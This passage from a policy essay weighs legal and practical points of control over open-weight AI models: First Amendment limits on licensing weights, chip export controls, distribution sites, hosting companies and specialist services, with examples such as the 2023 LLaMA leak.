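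Even if weights count as speech, a court could still uphold limits on publishing them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. If a court took this approach to weights, the government would have to show that its rule served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. A rule based on a model's measured ability to break into networks would probably be easier to defend than one based on the number of operations used in training, which would also cover models that have done well only at translation or mathematics.

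Restrictions on Chinese models raise a First Amendment question about the rights of Americans who want to use them. Foreign companies abroad can't claim First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive information from foreign sources. The Supreme Court relied on that right in 1965 when it struck down a law that required people to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

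Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts require them. The usual template is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. Under that ruling, a censor must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and a court must be able to review a refusal promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found that the encryption rules lacked such protections. These protections would place little burden on a regulator, and a developer waiting to release a model would at least know when to expect a decision.

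### Gates after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model, if they target the right chokepoints. The candidates are the chips that run models, the sites that distribute the weights, the companies that host models for others, and the specialists who adapt models.

| Gate | Who can refuse | What it can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
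| Chips | Chip makers and licensing officials | Training of the next large model | Chips already sold, and small models |
| Distribution | Sites that store weights | Casual users, and altered versions of a model | Private copies and foreign sites |
| Hosting | Companies that run models for customers | Most users of the largest models | People with their own hardware, and foreign hosts |
| Services | Specialists who adapt or install models | Customers without the skill to do it themselves | Skilled groups |

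Governments already restrict access to AI by controlling chip sales. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and began requiring licences for five more countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds some evidence that earlier controls limited the computing available to Chinese companies. They did not stop DeepSeek from publishing a competitive model, because its engineers found ways to manage with less computing. Just Security similarly argues that chip controls may gain time but can't determine who leads when developers in many countries share and adapt open models.

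Chip controls do much less to limit the use of models that are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could hold Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights, or 10 if the user compressed the weights to half that size. The January 2025 rule was aimed at clusters of thousands of chips. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* also notes that the seller can't control what customers do with chips after the sale.

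MacCarthy has more confidence in controls on distribution and hosting. People need somewhere to get the weights, such as Hugging Face, or somewhere to run them, such as Amazon's or Microsoft's servers, and these companies are all subject to American law. A ban would push dangerous models onto the black markets that trade in stolen credit cards and other contraband, where ordinary businesses would not look for them.

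An early attempt to limit the distribution of weights failed. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had shared them through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers, and Meta could not remove the copies with takedown notices. Kimi K3 is much larger, but it would still take only about two and a half days to download at 100 megabits per second. Sites can do more about altered versions, for example by removing copies with their safeguards stripped out. A careless misuser would then have to find another source or remove the safeguards themselves.

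Hosting looks like the most useful point of control. A company that runs Kimi K3 for customers can check who they are, filter their requests, keep records and close accounts. This gives it most of the control that Moonshot gave up, at least over its own customers. Like a DNA supplier, it can refuse a dangerous request. The Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues for abandoning export controls that don't work, also points to the firms that provide access to models.

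Checks on hosting would also leave downloads unrestricted. They would therefore avoid Just Security's objection to export controls on open models, which is that developers would have to vet everyone who wanted a copy, defeating the purpose of openness. A rule for hosting companies would not affect a hospital running a model on its own machines, and researchers could still study the weights.

Such a rule should depend on what a model can do. The executive order that officials considered in July would have singled out Chinese models. It would have hurt the many American start-ups that use them and ignored an equally capable model from France or the United States. A rule based on capability would also have to cover nearly all large hosts, or customers would switch to the ones it left out. American law can't easily reach hosts abroad, so MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, starting with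 the AI safety talks planned for September 2026. China might cooperate, since it has its own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons, but hosts in a single uncooperative country with enough chips could serve customers everywhere.

The last point of control is skilled help. American export law already restricts some of the support that Americans may give to foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, even when they send no controlled goods. Governments could also restrict retraining a model for attacks or installing it for such a customer. A customer who needs an outside specialist depends on someone who can refuse, as the agencies that bought FinFisher depended on its vendor. These restrictions would limit a poorly staffed security service more than a skilled criminal group, and they will limit fewer people as AI agents learn to do the specialist's work.
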